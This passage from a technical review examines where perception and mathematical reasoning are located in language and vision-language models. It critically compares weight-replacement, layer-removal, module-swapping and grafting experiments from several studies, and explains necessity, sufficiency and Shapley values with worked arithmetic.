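MathVista has 1,000 questions with public answers. If Chen and colleagues used those, the scores in the table imply about 460 general and 540 mathematical questions. The 3.5-point gain from merging would then be about 19 more correct answers on the mathematical questions, and the 3.0-point loss about 14 fewer on the general ones.

### Restoring Llama's weights in LLaVA

To locate what visual training had added, Chen and colleagues replaced LLaVA's weights with Llama's, testing the MLP and attention modules separately. In both, replacing early layers lowered the general score more than replacing later ones. The mathematics score rose consistently. They plot these changes by layer but do not give the numbers in the text.

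They conclude that the perceptual abilities LLaVA gained from visual training are mainly in the early layers, and that this training damaged its reasoning. The drop in the general score supports a narrower version of the first claim, that answering general questions depends on the changes visual training made to the early layers. But if those changes supplied perception in general, restoring Llama's weights there should also have lowered the score on the mathematical questions, which also include images.

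Several things could explain why it didn't. The mathematical questions may depend less on the image, or may rely on simpler features of it. The old weights may have restored enough reasoning ability to outweigh a loss of perception. The swap may also have changed how the model answers, for example by making it write more steps. Chen and colleagues measured answer length before and after merging, but the masking results cover only accuracy and can't distinguish between these explanations.

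A related experiment on an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, gives some support to the result for early layers. In *PlaM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed the original language model's attention weights back into part of the network. This is a partial version of reference replacement, since the fine-tuned weights still have some influence. The table shows changes in score on three tests: MMMU, which has college-level questions; the Chinese version of MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test; and GQA, which asks about objects and their relations in photographs.

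| Layers mixed with original weights | MMMU | MMBench (Chinese) | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −5.00 | −9.88 | −1.27 |
| Middle | −1.77 | −8.16 | −0.27 |
| Late | +0.56 | +0.34 | +0.31 |
| All | −3.55 | −14.43 | −1.85 |

The late-layer gains are the least secure results in this table, because Wang and colleagues tried different starting layers and mixing weights and reported the best settings for each model and task. Such tuning is less likely to explain the large losses from early and middle layers. But those losses did not recur in the study's four Qwen models, where mixing in early or middle layers changed scores by less than one point on every test scored in percentage points. The location of the important changes from visual training may therefore depend on the model and how its developers trained it.

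Wang and colleagues also blocked the language model's access to the image from a chosen layer upwards. Accuracy rose only a little as they let the first layers use the image, climbed steeply through the middle layers and then levelled off. This agrees with Chen and colleagues that late layers add little to perception, but it suggests that perception depends more on the middle layers than on the early ones.

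They also argue that visual training weakens a model's reasoning in text, which fits the rise in LLaVA's mathematics score. However, they place the damage in late layers, whereas Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as general and don't tie it to a particular depth.

### Restoring LLaVA's weights in the merged model

To locate the new mathematical ability, Chen and colleagues put LLaVA's weights back into the merged model. The mathematics score fell more when they did this in later layers, while the general score changed little. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on those later layers and that perception and reasoning "can be largely disentangled" in LLaVA's weights.

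The swap tests only what merging added. LLaVA already answered a quarter of the mathematical questions correctly, and this experiment can't locate whatever reasoning produced those answers, because both sets of weights contain it. The gain from merging is also small, since restoring LLaVA's weights everywhere would lower the score by 3.5 points, or about 19 questions. The language model has 64 attention and MLP modules, so if each contributed equally and independently, restoring one would lower the score by about a third of a question. A visible drop at a single module could mean that the gain is concentrated there, that the module works closely with others, or that a few answers changed by chance.

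It is unclear where the important region begins. It is described in the main text as "the later five or more layers", but in the figure caption the significant drop is "from 5 layer onwards". The model has 32 layers, so the last five (27–31, counting from 0) make up 16 per cent of them, while layers 5–31 make up 84 per cent.

The abstract uses the phrase "middle-to-late layers", which fits neither description exactly. The caption is probably more reliable, because it describes the region highlighted in the plot. If the caption is right, this experiment rules out only the first few layers as an important site of the added ability, and calling the rest of the network "later layers" overstates the result's precision.

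The drop might also come from shorter answers. If the merged model does better because it writes out more steps, putting LLaVA's weights in a late layer could lower the score by making the model stop sooner. The layer would then affect whether the model writes out its reasoning, while the reasoning itself could depend on many other layers. Comparing the lengths of the masked and unmasked models' answers would help test this.

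### Replacing weights with 1/N

Chen and colleagues next tried to measure each module's total contribution by setting its weights to 1/N, which, as calculated earlier, reduces an MLP's output to almost nothing. In LLaVA, early-to-middle layers now mattered most for both kinds of question. Masking there lowered the general score by about 25 points and the mathematics score by about 10, while masking later layers had less effect.

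They attribute the smaller drop in mathematics to LLaVA's weak mathematical ability, which they say makes it less sensitive to changes in its weights. The size of the two drops has a simpler explanation: the mathematics score had little room to fall. The masked model would score 51.7 − 25 = 26.7 on general questions and 25.4 − 10 = 15.4 on mathematical ones. If both drops came from the same module, its overall score would be

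$$0.46 \times 26.7 + 0.54 \times 15.4 \approx 20.6$$

Lu and colleagues report that random guessing scores 17.9 on the whole test and guessing the most frequent answers scores 26.3, so the masked model did little better than guessing. The drop was larger on general questions mainly because LLaVA started with a much higher score on them. As a share of the original score, the losses were closer, at 48 per cent for general questions and 39 per cent for mathematical ones.

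The same arithmetic affects the comparison between LLaVA and the merged model. Under the 1/N replacement, masking almost any layer hurt the merged model more than LLaVA on mathematical questions. On general questions, the early layers seemed to matter slightly less than before merging. Chen and colleagues conclude that merging spread reasoning ability through almost the whole network and caused a small loss of general knowledge.

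But before masking, the merged model scored 3.5 points higher in mathematics and 3.0 points lower on general questions. Suppose masking an early layer lowers both models' scores to 15.4 in mathematics and 26.7 on general questions. After merging, the drop in mathematics would then grow from 10.0 to 13.5 points and the drop on general questions would shrink from 25.0 to 22.0, even if the layer had the same role in both models. Both changes are in the direction that Chen and colleagues report.

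This can't fully explain the later layers, where LLaVA loses little accuracy and stays well above chance. Any extra loss there must mean that the merged model's improvement is easier to disrupt. Longer answers could have this effect even if the layer's function hasn't changed. For example, if a damaged layer caused a fatal error at a hypothetical rate of one token in a thousand, a 100-token answer would avoid such errors 90 per cent of the time, but a 250-token answer only 78 per cent. A model that writes more steps could therefore become more vulnerable to damage in every layer.

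### Single or cumulative replacement

All these interpretations depend on the assumption that Chen and colleagues replaced one layer at a time. Their word "progressively" is ambiguous, but later in the paper they write that they "masked individual modules". The documentation for their code, *VLM Merging*, doesn't clarify this, because it lists five ways to merge models but no masking option.

The results suggest that each replacement was made separately. If replacements had accumulated from the input upward, the general score should have been lowest near the output, where almost all of LLaVA's language model would have reverted to Llama's weights. But Chen and colleagues found the larger effect in early layers.

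Replacing layers from the output down could produce that result, but it doesn't fit the merged model's mathematics scores. The loss should have been greatest near the input, once LLaVA's weights had replaced nearly all the merged ones, whereas the reported loss was greater in later layers. So neither direction fits both experiments, assuming both used the same order and scores fell fairly steadily as more layers reverted.

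### Why the two maps of reasoning differ

Restoring LLaVA's weights in the merged model suggests that later layers matter most for mathematics, while 1/N replacement in LLaVA suggests that early-to-middle layers do. These results can both be correct. For any one module, let *S* be the unmasked score, *S*_old the score with reference weights in that module, and *S*_1/N the score with 1/N there. Then

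$$S - S_{1/N} = (S - S_{\mathrm{old}}) + (S_{\mathrm{old}} - S_{1/N})$$

The left side is the drop under destructive replacement. The first term on the right is the drop under reference replacement, and the second is how much the old weights were already contributing. The table applies this to the merged model's mathematics score of 28.9, with invented masked scores for an early and a late module.

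| | Early module | Late module |
|---|---|---|
| Score with LLaVA's weights | 28.5 | 26.5 |
| Score with 1/N | 16.0 | 25.0 |
| Drop under reference replacement | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Contribution of the old weights | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Drop under 1/N | 12.9 | 3.9 |

The score depends far more on the early module than on the late one, so 1/N replacement ranks the early module first. But merging hardly improved the early module, and more of the improvement depends on the late one, so reference replacement ranks the late module first.

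In LLaVA, setting weights in early-to-middle layers to 1/N lowered the mathematics score by up to 10 points, while restoring Llama's weights raised it. Llama's weights in those layers must therefore have contributed at least the 10 points that were lost. This means the layers were already useful for mathematical questions before visual training, when the model had been trained only on text, even if in LLaVA they now also process vectors from an image.

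Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers matter for mathematics because the model has to perceive the image correctly before it can reason about it. This is plausible, but the 1/N experiment doesn't test it, because ruining an early layer could equally prevent the model from understanding the words of the question. Asking the same questions with a written description in place of the image would help separate the two explanations. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, tested another vision-language model on text-only mathematics while skipping single layers, and found that late layers mattered most.

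In LLaVA, general questions rely most on what visual training changed in early layers, and the improvement in mathematics relies more on what merging changed in the layers after them. In their summary for general readers, Chen and colleagues go beyond these findings about weight changes and locate the skills themselves, with image recognition in early layers and reasoning in later ones. The 1/N results don't support dividing the whole network this way, because both kinds of question also need the early-to-middle layers.

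*FRISM* (2026), a later paper proposing a more fine-grained merging method, also disputes the claim that the two abilities are largely separate. It argues that adjusting the balance between a vision model and a reasoning model layer by layer entangles the two abilities, so one of them always suffers. Chen and colleagues' merged model shows a trade-off of this kind, losing 3.0 points on general questions while gaining 3.5 in mathematics. But they used the same λ in every layer, so this result alone doesn't rule out that a better choice of layers could avoid the loss.

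Chen and colleagues ran the masking experiments only on LLaVA and its merged version. Judging by their other merges, the map of added reasoning may be hard to reproduce in other models. Merging with Dart-Prop lowered the mathematics score of Idefics2-8B, a model based on Mistral, from 47.4 to 46.1, and merging Qwen2-VL with its own family's mathematics model lowered it from 54.1 to 53.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned much of the same material from text. Without a gain on these questions, there would be no improvement to locate by restoring the original weights. Destructive replacement would still work, and it would be more informative than in LLaVA, because both models score far enough above guessing to show a large drop in mathematics.

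## Do studies of language models agree on where mathematical reasoning sits?

Two 2025 studies of text-only language models seem at first to disagree about where mathematical reasoning sits. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) attributes it to one type of module, the output projection of attention. Nepal and colleagues attribute it to a few particular layers, which are already critical before a model is trained specifically for reasoning.

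### The size of the weight changes

Shao and Wu compare pairs of models with the same architecture. Each pair consists of an ordinary Qwen or Llama model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by fine-tuning on long worked solutions. They hypothesize that in a model that reasons well, the output projection (attention's output matrix) "is the single or at least the most important module".

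They first measured how much each type of module had changed during fine-tuning. The output projection had changed most in the model pairs with 7, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, and at 14 and 32 billion it had changed at least twice as much as any other module. At 1.5 billion, it had changed second most. They also divided each weight's change by its original value. The distribution of these ratios had two peaks for the output projection and a single peak around zero for every other module.

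He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found a similar anomaly using a different method. They compared singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Post-training mostly multiplied these values by a common factor, but in every reasoning model they examined, the factor was larger for the output projection than for the other matrices.

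The measurements show that something unusual happens to this matrix, but not that reasoning depends on it. He and Cao argue that the larger values instead concentrate the model's predictions on a few tokens. When stopping and continuing are similarly likely, this makes the token that ends the answer less likely, so the output gets longer.

### Swapping one type of module

Shao and Wu next ran an insertion test on the 1.5-billion-parameter pair. They copied one type of module from the reasoning model into every layer of the base model, without further training. They tested the result on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school mathematics competition. The number of problems solved in the table is calculated from the reported accuracy.

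| Model | Accuracy | Problems solved | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| With new output projections | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
| With new query, key and value matrices | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| With new MLPs | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| Reasoning model | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

The new output projections accounted for four of the five problems that separate the base model from the reasoning model. This is striking for a hybrid that nobody trained, but the test had only 30 problems, so the result rests on very few answers.

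The two scores of zero are weaker evidence than they look. The hybrid with new MLPs repeated phrases about walking speeds instead of solving a problem about a walk. If a model can't write sentences, we can't tell from its score whether its MLPs contain anything useful for reasoning. The low score may only mean that the new MLPs don't work with the old attention modules.

Replacing the output projections stopped helping at 7 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed about the same, although the answers still became longer. Shao and Wu attribute this to a mismatch in the normalisation weights, which differ more between the two models at this size. But when they copied those weights across as well, the hybrid still failed to reason effectively. They suggest that the new normalisation weights were then incompatible with the rest of the base model. This is possible, but it leaves the mismatch explanation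 without direct support.

Longer answers without better accuracy would be expected if the output projection mainly affects when the model stops. Length could also explain part of the gain at 1.5 billion parameters, where the successful hybrid produced answers more than twice as long as the base model's. But length alone can't explain the gain, because the hybrid with new MLPs produced the longest answers and solved no problems.

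### Training with the other modules frozen

Because the swap failed in larger models, Shao and Wu instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions, freezing some of the modules in each run. In every run they also trained the normalisation weights, the embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors) and the output head (which turns the final vectors into predictions). Training did not converge when the embeddings and head were frozen.

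The table gives accuracy in per cent. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Model and modules trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, before training | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| 32B, embeddings and head only | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| 32B, plus output projection | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| 32B, plus all four attention matrices | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
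| 32B, everything | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |
| 14B, before training | 13.3 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| 14B, embeddings and head only | 13.3 | 72.2 | 41.4 |
| 14B, plus output projection | 26.6 | 84.8 | 48.5 |
| 14B, plus all four attention matrices | 23.3 | 85.4 | 49.0 |
| 14B, everything | 26.6 | 87.2 | 53.0 |

Training only the output projection matched full training on AIME, and it ran about three times as fast in the 32B model. It fell short on the other tests. In the 32B model, it added 5.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 7.0 for full training, but only 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond, compared with 10.6.

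These runs show that the output projection can learn a good deal when most of the network is frozen, but not that it is better suited to this than other components. No run trained only the MLPs, or only the query, key and value matrices, alongside the embeddings and head. The output projections of the 32B model contain about 1.7 billion weights, and training a similar number of MLP weights might have worked just as well.

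The experiment also doesn't show where the change occurs in a model trained with nothing frozen. When training can update only one type of module, it has to make all its changes there, even if it would otherwise have made much of the change elsewhere.

### Destroying modules

In their last test, Shao and Wu damaged Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, by zeroing or randomising one type of module throughout layers 5–30. They chose this range because damage to the earliest or latest layers always produced nonsense, and damage to more layers often did. They then graded the output on four levels: random tokens, normal sentences that don't fit the context, sensible conversation without difficult reasoning, and correct reasoning.

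After Shao and Wu destroyed the output projections, the model could still hold a sensible conversation. Zeroing the value matrices had the same result, while randomising them produced sentences that didn't fit the context. Destroying the query matrices, the key matrices or any of the three MLP matrices produced nonsense. They conjecture from this that the output projection is mainly responsible for reasoning and the other modules for conversation.

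The grades are for the one sample conversation illustrated in the paper, which reports similar patterns in others. More importantly, the test measured only conversation, and a model's ability to chat without certain modules doesn't show that it needs them to reason.

The attention results also conflict with the proposed division of labour. Zeroing an output projection switches off the whole attention module, including any contribution from the query and key matrices. If the model can still converse after that, it doesn't need those matrices for conversation in these layers either. Zeroing the query and key matrices probably does more harm than zeroing the output projection because the module then keeps adding unweighted averages to the residual stream, which may badly corrupt it over 26 layers.

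### Removing whole layers

Nepal and colleagues studied depth by zeroing one layer at a time in four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one distilled from a larger reasoning model (trained on its answers), and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tested each altered model on 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA.

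In the Qwen models, mathematics depended most on layer 23 and, less strongly, on its neighbours. In the Llama models it depended on layers 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent, and the same layers were critical in all four versions and at all five difficulty levels and in all seven subject areas of MATH-500. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the models unable to write coherent text.

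On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 per cent, and no layer stood out. In the preprint, Nepal and colleagues describe factual recall as having no critical layers. They are more cautious in the abstract of the conference version, where they report only "relatively smaller drops".

The test format could explain part of the contrast. A trivia answer can be a single name, while a word problem takes many steps, and one error can make the later steps wrong. The sample answers fit this explanation. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model planned its solution to a reading-speed problem correctly but calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the Llama base model calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96. Both models still wrote fluently and chose reasonable steps, so the removed layers may have mattered more for arithmetic than for reasoning in general.

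Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, a later paper that Nepal also worked on. They gave the models 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether the first token of the answer was right. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy sharply. Errors that build up over a long solution can't explain this loss, because the model had to produce only one token.

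They also found that the damage goes beyond mathematics. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased the number of mismatched brackets in its computer code, whereas most removals had little effect on its summaries of news articles. "Reasoning layer" is therefore an imprecise name for layer 23, because the known failures are in basic operations such as arithmetic rather than in reasoning as a whole, and because writing code also depends on the layer.

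### Why the two answers can both be right

Shao and Wu compare types of module by changing the output projections in many layers together, whereas Nepal and colleagues compare layers by removing everything in one layer. The output projection of layer 23 belongs to both a type of module and a layer, so finding that one type of module is important doesn't rule out an important layer.

The studies also measure different things. The weight changes and the swap measure what fine-tuning added, while zeroing a layer measures everything the network needs from it. As in LLaVA, the two kinds of measurement can identify different layers.

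This also limits what the stable map of critical layers can show. Suppose a base model scores 60, and 10 without layer 23. After fine-tuning, it scores 80, and still 10 without layer 23. The layer is critical both times, but the model's 20-point gain could come entirely from changes in other layers. Nepal and colleagues' finding shows that no new layer became indispensable in the models they tested, but not that fine-tuning worked mainly through the layers that were already critical. Testing that would require restoring the base model's weights one layer at a time.

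The two studies do conflict on how much reasoning depends on the output projection, which is part of attention. Nepal and colleagues also zeroed attention and the MLP separately in the instruction-tuned models. In layer 23 of Qwen and layer 15 of Llama, both contributed to the drop. In layer 18 of Llama, removing attention had little effect, while removing the MLP did almost as much damage as removing the whole layer. The output projection therefore can't be why layer 18 is critical. It could still contain much of what fine-tuning added, but this result doesn't fit the stronger claim that it dominates a model's reasoning ability.

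### Both questions in the same pair of models

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, come closest to joining the two approaches. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from it on GSM8K. In both models, removing a whole early or middle layer lowered accuracy by 60 points or more in the worst cases. Restoring only the original output projection in one layer of the reasoning model lowered accuracy by at most 6 points. These losses were also in early and middle layers, and restoring the projection in later layers had little effect.

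The tenfold difference reflects both the size of the component and what was done to it, because one experiment removed a whole layer and the other reverted a single matrix. The reversion result suggests that no single output projection carries a large share of the improvement in this model. Song and colleagues didn't revert the other types of module in the same way, so we can't tell from their results whether the output projection carries more of the improvement than, for example, the MLP.

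Their distilled model was slightly more robust than the original in its deeper layers, but it was still vulnerable in the same broad region. They conclude that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly across depth, which differs from the stable map mostly in emphasis.

*Thinking Sparks!* poses a more serious challenge to the idea that post-training builds nothing new. It studied the same 1.5-billion-parameter pair as Shao and Wu, using a method based on activation patching to find the attention heads that were active on competition problems. About two-thirds of the heads active in the base model remained active after distillation, and many new ones became active, mostly in early and middle layers. A layer can therefore stay critical while the set of active heads inside it changes, and removing whole layers would not reveal that change.

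It is less clear that reasoning depends on the new heads. Zeroing between five and ten of them lowered the small reasoning model's AIME 2024 score from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem, and its AIME 2025 score from 26.6 to 16.6. The same kind of intervention on the 7-billion-parameter version raised its AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3.

### Evidence from 2026

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest new test of how deep in the network mathematical reasoning sits, using six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In each set, they measured how similar the activations were in different parts of the network, and looked for the block of neighbouring layers where this pattern of similarity differed most between the base and reasoning models. They then copied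 all the weights in that block from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model.

Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on 87 MATH problems, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025, although the Llama model lost 1.9 points on AIME 2024. Blocks of the same width that didn't overlap with the chosen one lowered accuracy on average.

In Llama, Lee and colleagues selected layers 15–22, which include the two layers that Nepal and colleagues found critical, 15 and 18. This agreement is encouraging but modest, because about a fifth of all eight-layer blocks in a 32-layer model contain both layers. Lee and colleagues also used a stricter threshold for Llama than for the other models, because their usual one selected 15 layers.

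Their results count more clearly against using the size of weight changes to judge which layers matter. Across the layers, the shift in activations had almost no correlation with the size of the weight change (a median of −0.014). Blocks of the same width placed around the largest weight changes produced worse models than the chosen blocks in all 18 combinations of model and test. This doesn't refute Shao and Wu's first test, because they compared types of module rather than layers, but it makes a large weight change weaker evidence of importance.

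These transplants also worked in models with 7 billion or more parameters, where swapping output projections alone had failed. They included the MLPs, even though replacing the MLPs in every layer had made Shao and Wu's small model produce nonsense. The transplants plausibly worked because copying complete layers keeps each MLP with the attention module it was trained alongside. If so, the MLP swap failed because the swapped MLPs were incompatible with the rest of the model, and its failure shouldn't count as evidence that MLPs matter little for reasoning.

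Lee and colleagues tested whether longer answers could explain the gains. They took five of the original instruction-tuned models and, whenever one stopped early, added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This didn't consistently reproduce the benefit, although in two models a forced continuation beat the transplant on the MATH problems. Length is therefore at most a partial explanation, and its importance varies between models.

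*ReasonAny* (2026) gives a third kind of answer, locating reasoning in individual weights rather than in layers or types of module. It ranks weights by their gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a small change in each weight. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.18 on GSM8K when given only the 10 per cent of reasoning-related weight changes with the lowest gradients, but its performance collapsed when given those with the highest. The paper concludes that reasoning sits mainly in the low-gradient weights. But changing these weights may have little effect on the model, so part of the score could come from ability the base model already had.

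Results for newer models don't point to a single location for mathematical reasoning. Song and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B and found large drops in GSM8K performance at layers 6, 23 and 35. The match with layer 23 in Qwen2.5-7B is probably a coincidence, because that model has 28 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, so the two layers are at different relative depths. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads that combine reasoning steps are concentrated in the middle layers of the Qwen3-8B base model, while related signals extend over a wider range of depths in the 14-billion-parameter version.

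Testing smaller units doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one selected attention head lowered GSM8K accuracy from 60.4 to 2.6 per cent in one model and from 68.8 to 1.4 per cent in another. In the second model, however, removing one of three randomly chosen early heads also lowered accuracy by 45.4 points, so a large drop doesn't by itself show that mathematical reasoning sits in the selected head. The paper draws no conclusion from the experiment, but proposes comparing the selected head with 10 to 20 random ones in each band of layers and checking whether the damaged model can still give its answer in the required format.

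## Does putting a layer's new weights in give the same answer as taking them out?

Chen and colleagues took new weights out of a model, while Shao and Wu, and later Lee and colleagues, put new weights in. These two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Taking weights out (the removal test) is a test of necessity: whether the fine-tuned model still performs well without the new weights in one layer. Putting them in (the insertion test) is a test of sufficiency: whether the new weights in that layer are enough to improve the reference model. Let *S*(*A*) be the score of a hybrid with fine-tuned weights in the set of layers *A* and reference weights everywhere else, and let *N* be the set of all layers. The removal drop and the insertion gain for layer *l* are

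$$D_l = S(N) - S(N \setminus \{l\}) \qquad\qquad I_l = S(\{l\}) - S(\varnothing)$$

Necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree. A layer is fully necessary if removing its new weights loses the whole gain from fine-tuning, and fully sufficient if inserting them produces the whole gain. Both also depend on the other layers, which all have new weights in the removal test and old weights in the insertion test.

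Suppose a model has two layers, and fine-tuning raises its score from 40 to 80. The table shows three ways the layers could produce that gain.

| | Either layer suffices | Both are needed | Each adds its own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both layers old | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Score with one layer new | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Score with both layers new | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drop from removing one | 0 | 40 | 20 |
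| Gain from inserting one | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value of each layer | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If either layer is enough on its own, a researcher who runs only removal tests will find no drop and may conclude that neither layer matters. A researcher who runs only insertion tests may make the same mistake when both layers are needed. The tests agree only in the last column, where the layers don't interact.

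Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to describe the same problem in activation patching. Copying activations from a corrupted run into a clean one reveals both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate. Copying in the other direction gives the opposite result.

In the two-layer model, removing A's new weights leaves the same hybrid as inserting B's, so the drop from removing A and the gain from inserting B add up to 40. In a 32-layer model, removing one layer's new weights is the same as inserting those of the other 31. The removal test therefore uses a hybrid with 31 new layers, while the insertion test uses a hybrid with only one. Layers that can be reset without harm one at a time but not together, like those in the image classifiers described earlier, resemble the first column.

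The difference *D* − *I* indicates how a layer interacts with the rest. A positive difference means that the layer's new weights contribute more when other layers also have their new weights, and a negative one means that other layers can partly replace them. With more than two layers, the difference is the sum of all the interactions that involve the layer, so positive and negative interactions can cancel.

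### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a shared gain, is one way to combine the two tests. Start with the reference model, insert the new layers one by one in some order, and record how much the score changes when layer *l* goes in. Then average that change over every possible order:

$$\phi_l = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[S(P_{\pi,l}\cup\{l\}) - S(P_{\pi,l})\big]$$

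Here *n* is the number of layers, π is an order, and *P* is the set of layers inserted before *l* in that order. With two layers, each is inserted first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of its insertion gain and its removal drop. This is (40 + 0)/2 = 20 if either layer suffices and (0 + 40)/2 = 20 if both are needed.

Shapley values always add up to the whole gain, which makes them useful for dividing credit. But they don't distinguish the first case, where a developer could restore either layer's old weights without losing any of the gain, from the second, where restoring either would lose all of it. Computing them exactly for a 32-layer model would also require testing about 4.3 billion hybrids, so in practice a researcher would have to average over a random sample of orders. The removal and insertion tests together need only 64 hybrids and the two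 original models.

### An example with two routes

Nief and colleagues found a mixture of these patterns in real networks. They fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in films. They then used the new weights to process certain tokens and the old weights for the rest. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most likely predictions.

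The new weights mattered at two positions, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer. Using them only at these positions nearly recovered the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else left accuracy near zero, so the pair was both sufficient and necessary.

Separately, they behaved differently in different models. For some models and sentence templates, new weights at one of the two positions were enough for good performance. With old weights at the last token alone, three of the models fell to near zero, but GPT-2 XL did much better. The last position was therefore necessary in three models and partly replaceable in the fourth. (These swaps were by position in the text, so they don't show which layers were responsible.)

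### Grafting a small fraction of the weights

An insertion test can use any set of weights, including one chosen by an algorithm. In an influential early study, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, searched for the smallest set of new weights that would make an old model perform like the fine-tuned one. They called inserting such a set "grafting". They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, separately on 13 classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each task, they looked for a mask γ that solves

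$$\min_{\gamma}\; L\big(\gamma\circ\theta^{\mathrm{ft}} + (1-\gamma)\circ\theta^{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad\text{with at most } s \text{ ones in } \gamma$$

where *L* is the error on the task's training examples. A mask of zeros and ones has no slope for an algorithm to follow, so they let its entries take values in between and adjusted them by gradient descent. They started from the 0.001 per cent of weights that had moved furthest in fine-tuning and took only 100 steps. The final mask covered at most 0.01 per cent of the weights, fewer than 8,500.

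The table shows results for four tasks with 4,096 training examples per class. The scores are accuracy in per cent, except for QQP, which uses F1, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses. For the last column, the researchers started again from the old model and trained only the weights in the mask.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Graft | Only the masked weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
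| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.2 |
| AG News (topic) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 87.4 |
| QQP (whether two questions match) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 78.1 |

Panigrahi and colleagues report that grafts recover more than 95 per cent of performance, measured by final score rather than by improvement from fine-tuning. On QNLI, where guessing scores about 50 per cent, the graft kept 96 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. If the model was only guessing before fine-tuning, the graft kept 34.7 of the 38 points that fine-tuning added, or 91 per cent. With 64 training examples per class, the grafts for three of the 13 tasks recovered slightly less than 95 per cent of the final score.

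Grafting the weights that had moved furthest, without further adjustment, worked much worse than grafting the same number of weights found by the search, and so did grafting random sets. When the researchers set the remaining weights to zero instead of restoring their old values, the network showed no skill at the task, even with 90 per cent of its weights kept. The 8,500 weights are therefore sufficient only when the rest of the network keeps the reference model's weights.

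These results came from models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Panigrahi and colleagues also tried AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, and found no small grafts that worked well. This is probably because AdamW rescales each step by the weight's recent gradients, so even weights with little influence move noticeably and the improvement is spread over many of them. Small grafts worked again when the researchers added a penalty on the total size of the weight changes during fine-tuning. So whether a skill is confined to a few weights may depend as much on the optimiser as on the skill.

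The one exception was a single model they trained with AdamW on eight tasks at once, where small task-specific grafts worked without the penalty. They speculate that learning several tasks at once makes the model more likely to keep the tasks separate.

### Does a learned mask find a skill or build one?

The search for a mask uses labelled examples of the task, so it is itself a form of training. It can't set a weight to a new value, but it can choose between two values for each of tens of millions of weights. There are roughly 2 to the power of 125,000 ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million, so the choice alone could in principle record 125,000 yes-or-no facts, slightly more than the number of labels in the QNLI training set. A successful mask could therefore contain a solution that the fine-tuned model never used.

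If the search could build a skill out of any set of weight changes, it should also have succeeded on the AdamW models, but it did not. *Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the method, provides stronger evidence against this idea. It penalises larger masks and recovered 99 per cent of fine-tuned performance with 1 per cent of the weights. Its search can work with as few as eight examples per class, or sixteen labels for a two-class task. That is far too few to teach the task from nothing, so most of the skill must come from the fine-tuned values.

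But a graft and the fine-tuned model don't make all the same mistakes. On QNLI, they gave the same answer to 88.9 per cent of the questions. Each question has only two possible answers, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Given the fine-tuned model's accuracy of 88.0 per cent and the graft's 84.7 per cent, only the graft must have been right on about 3.9 per cent of the questions, and only the fine-tuned model on about 7.2 per cent. The graft's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with an average error of 1.0 points compared with 10.2 for the fine-tuned model. When the researchers tested the QNLI models on related tasks with a different kind of text, the graft did around five points better. Leaving out most of the weight change evidently removes some harmful effects of fine-tuning as well as some skill.

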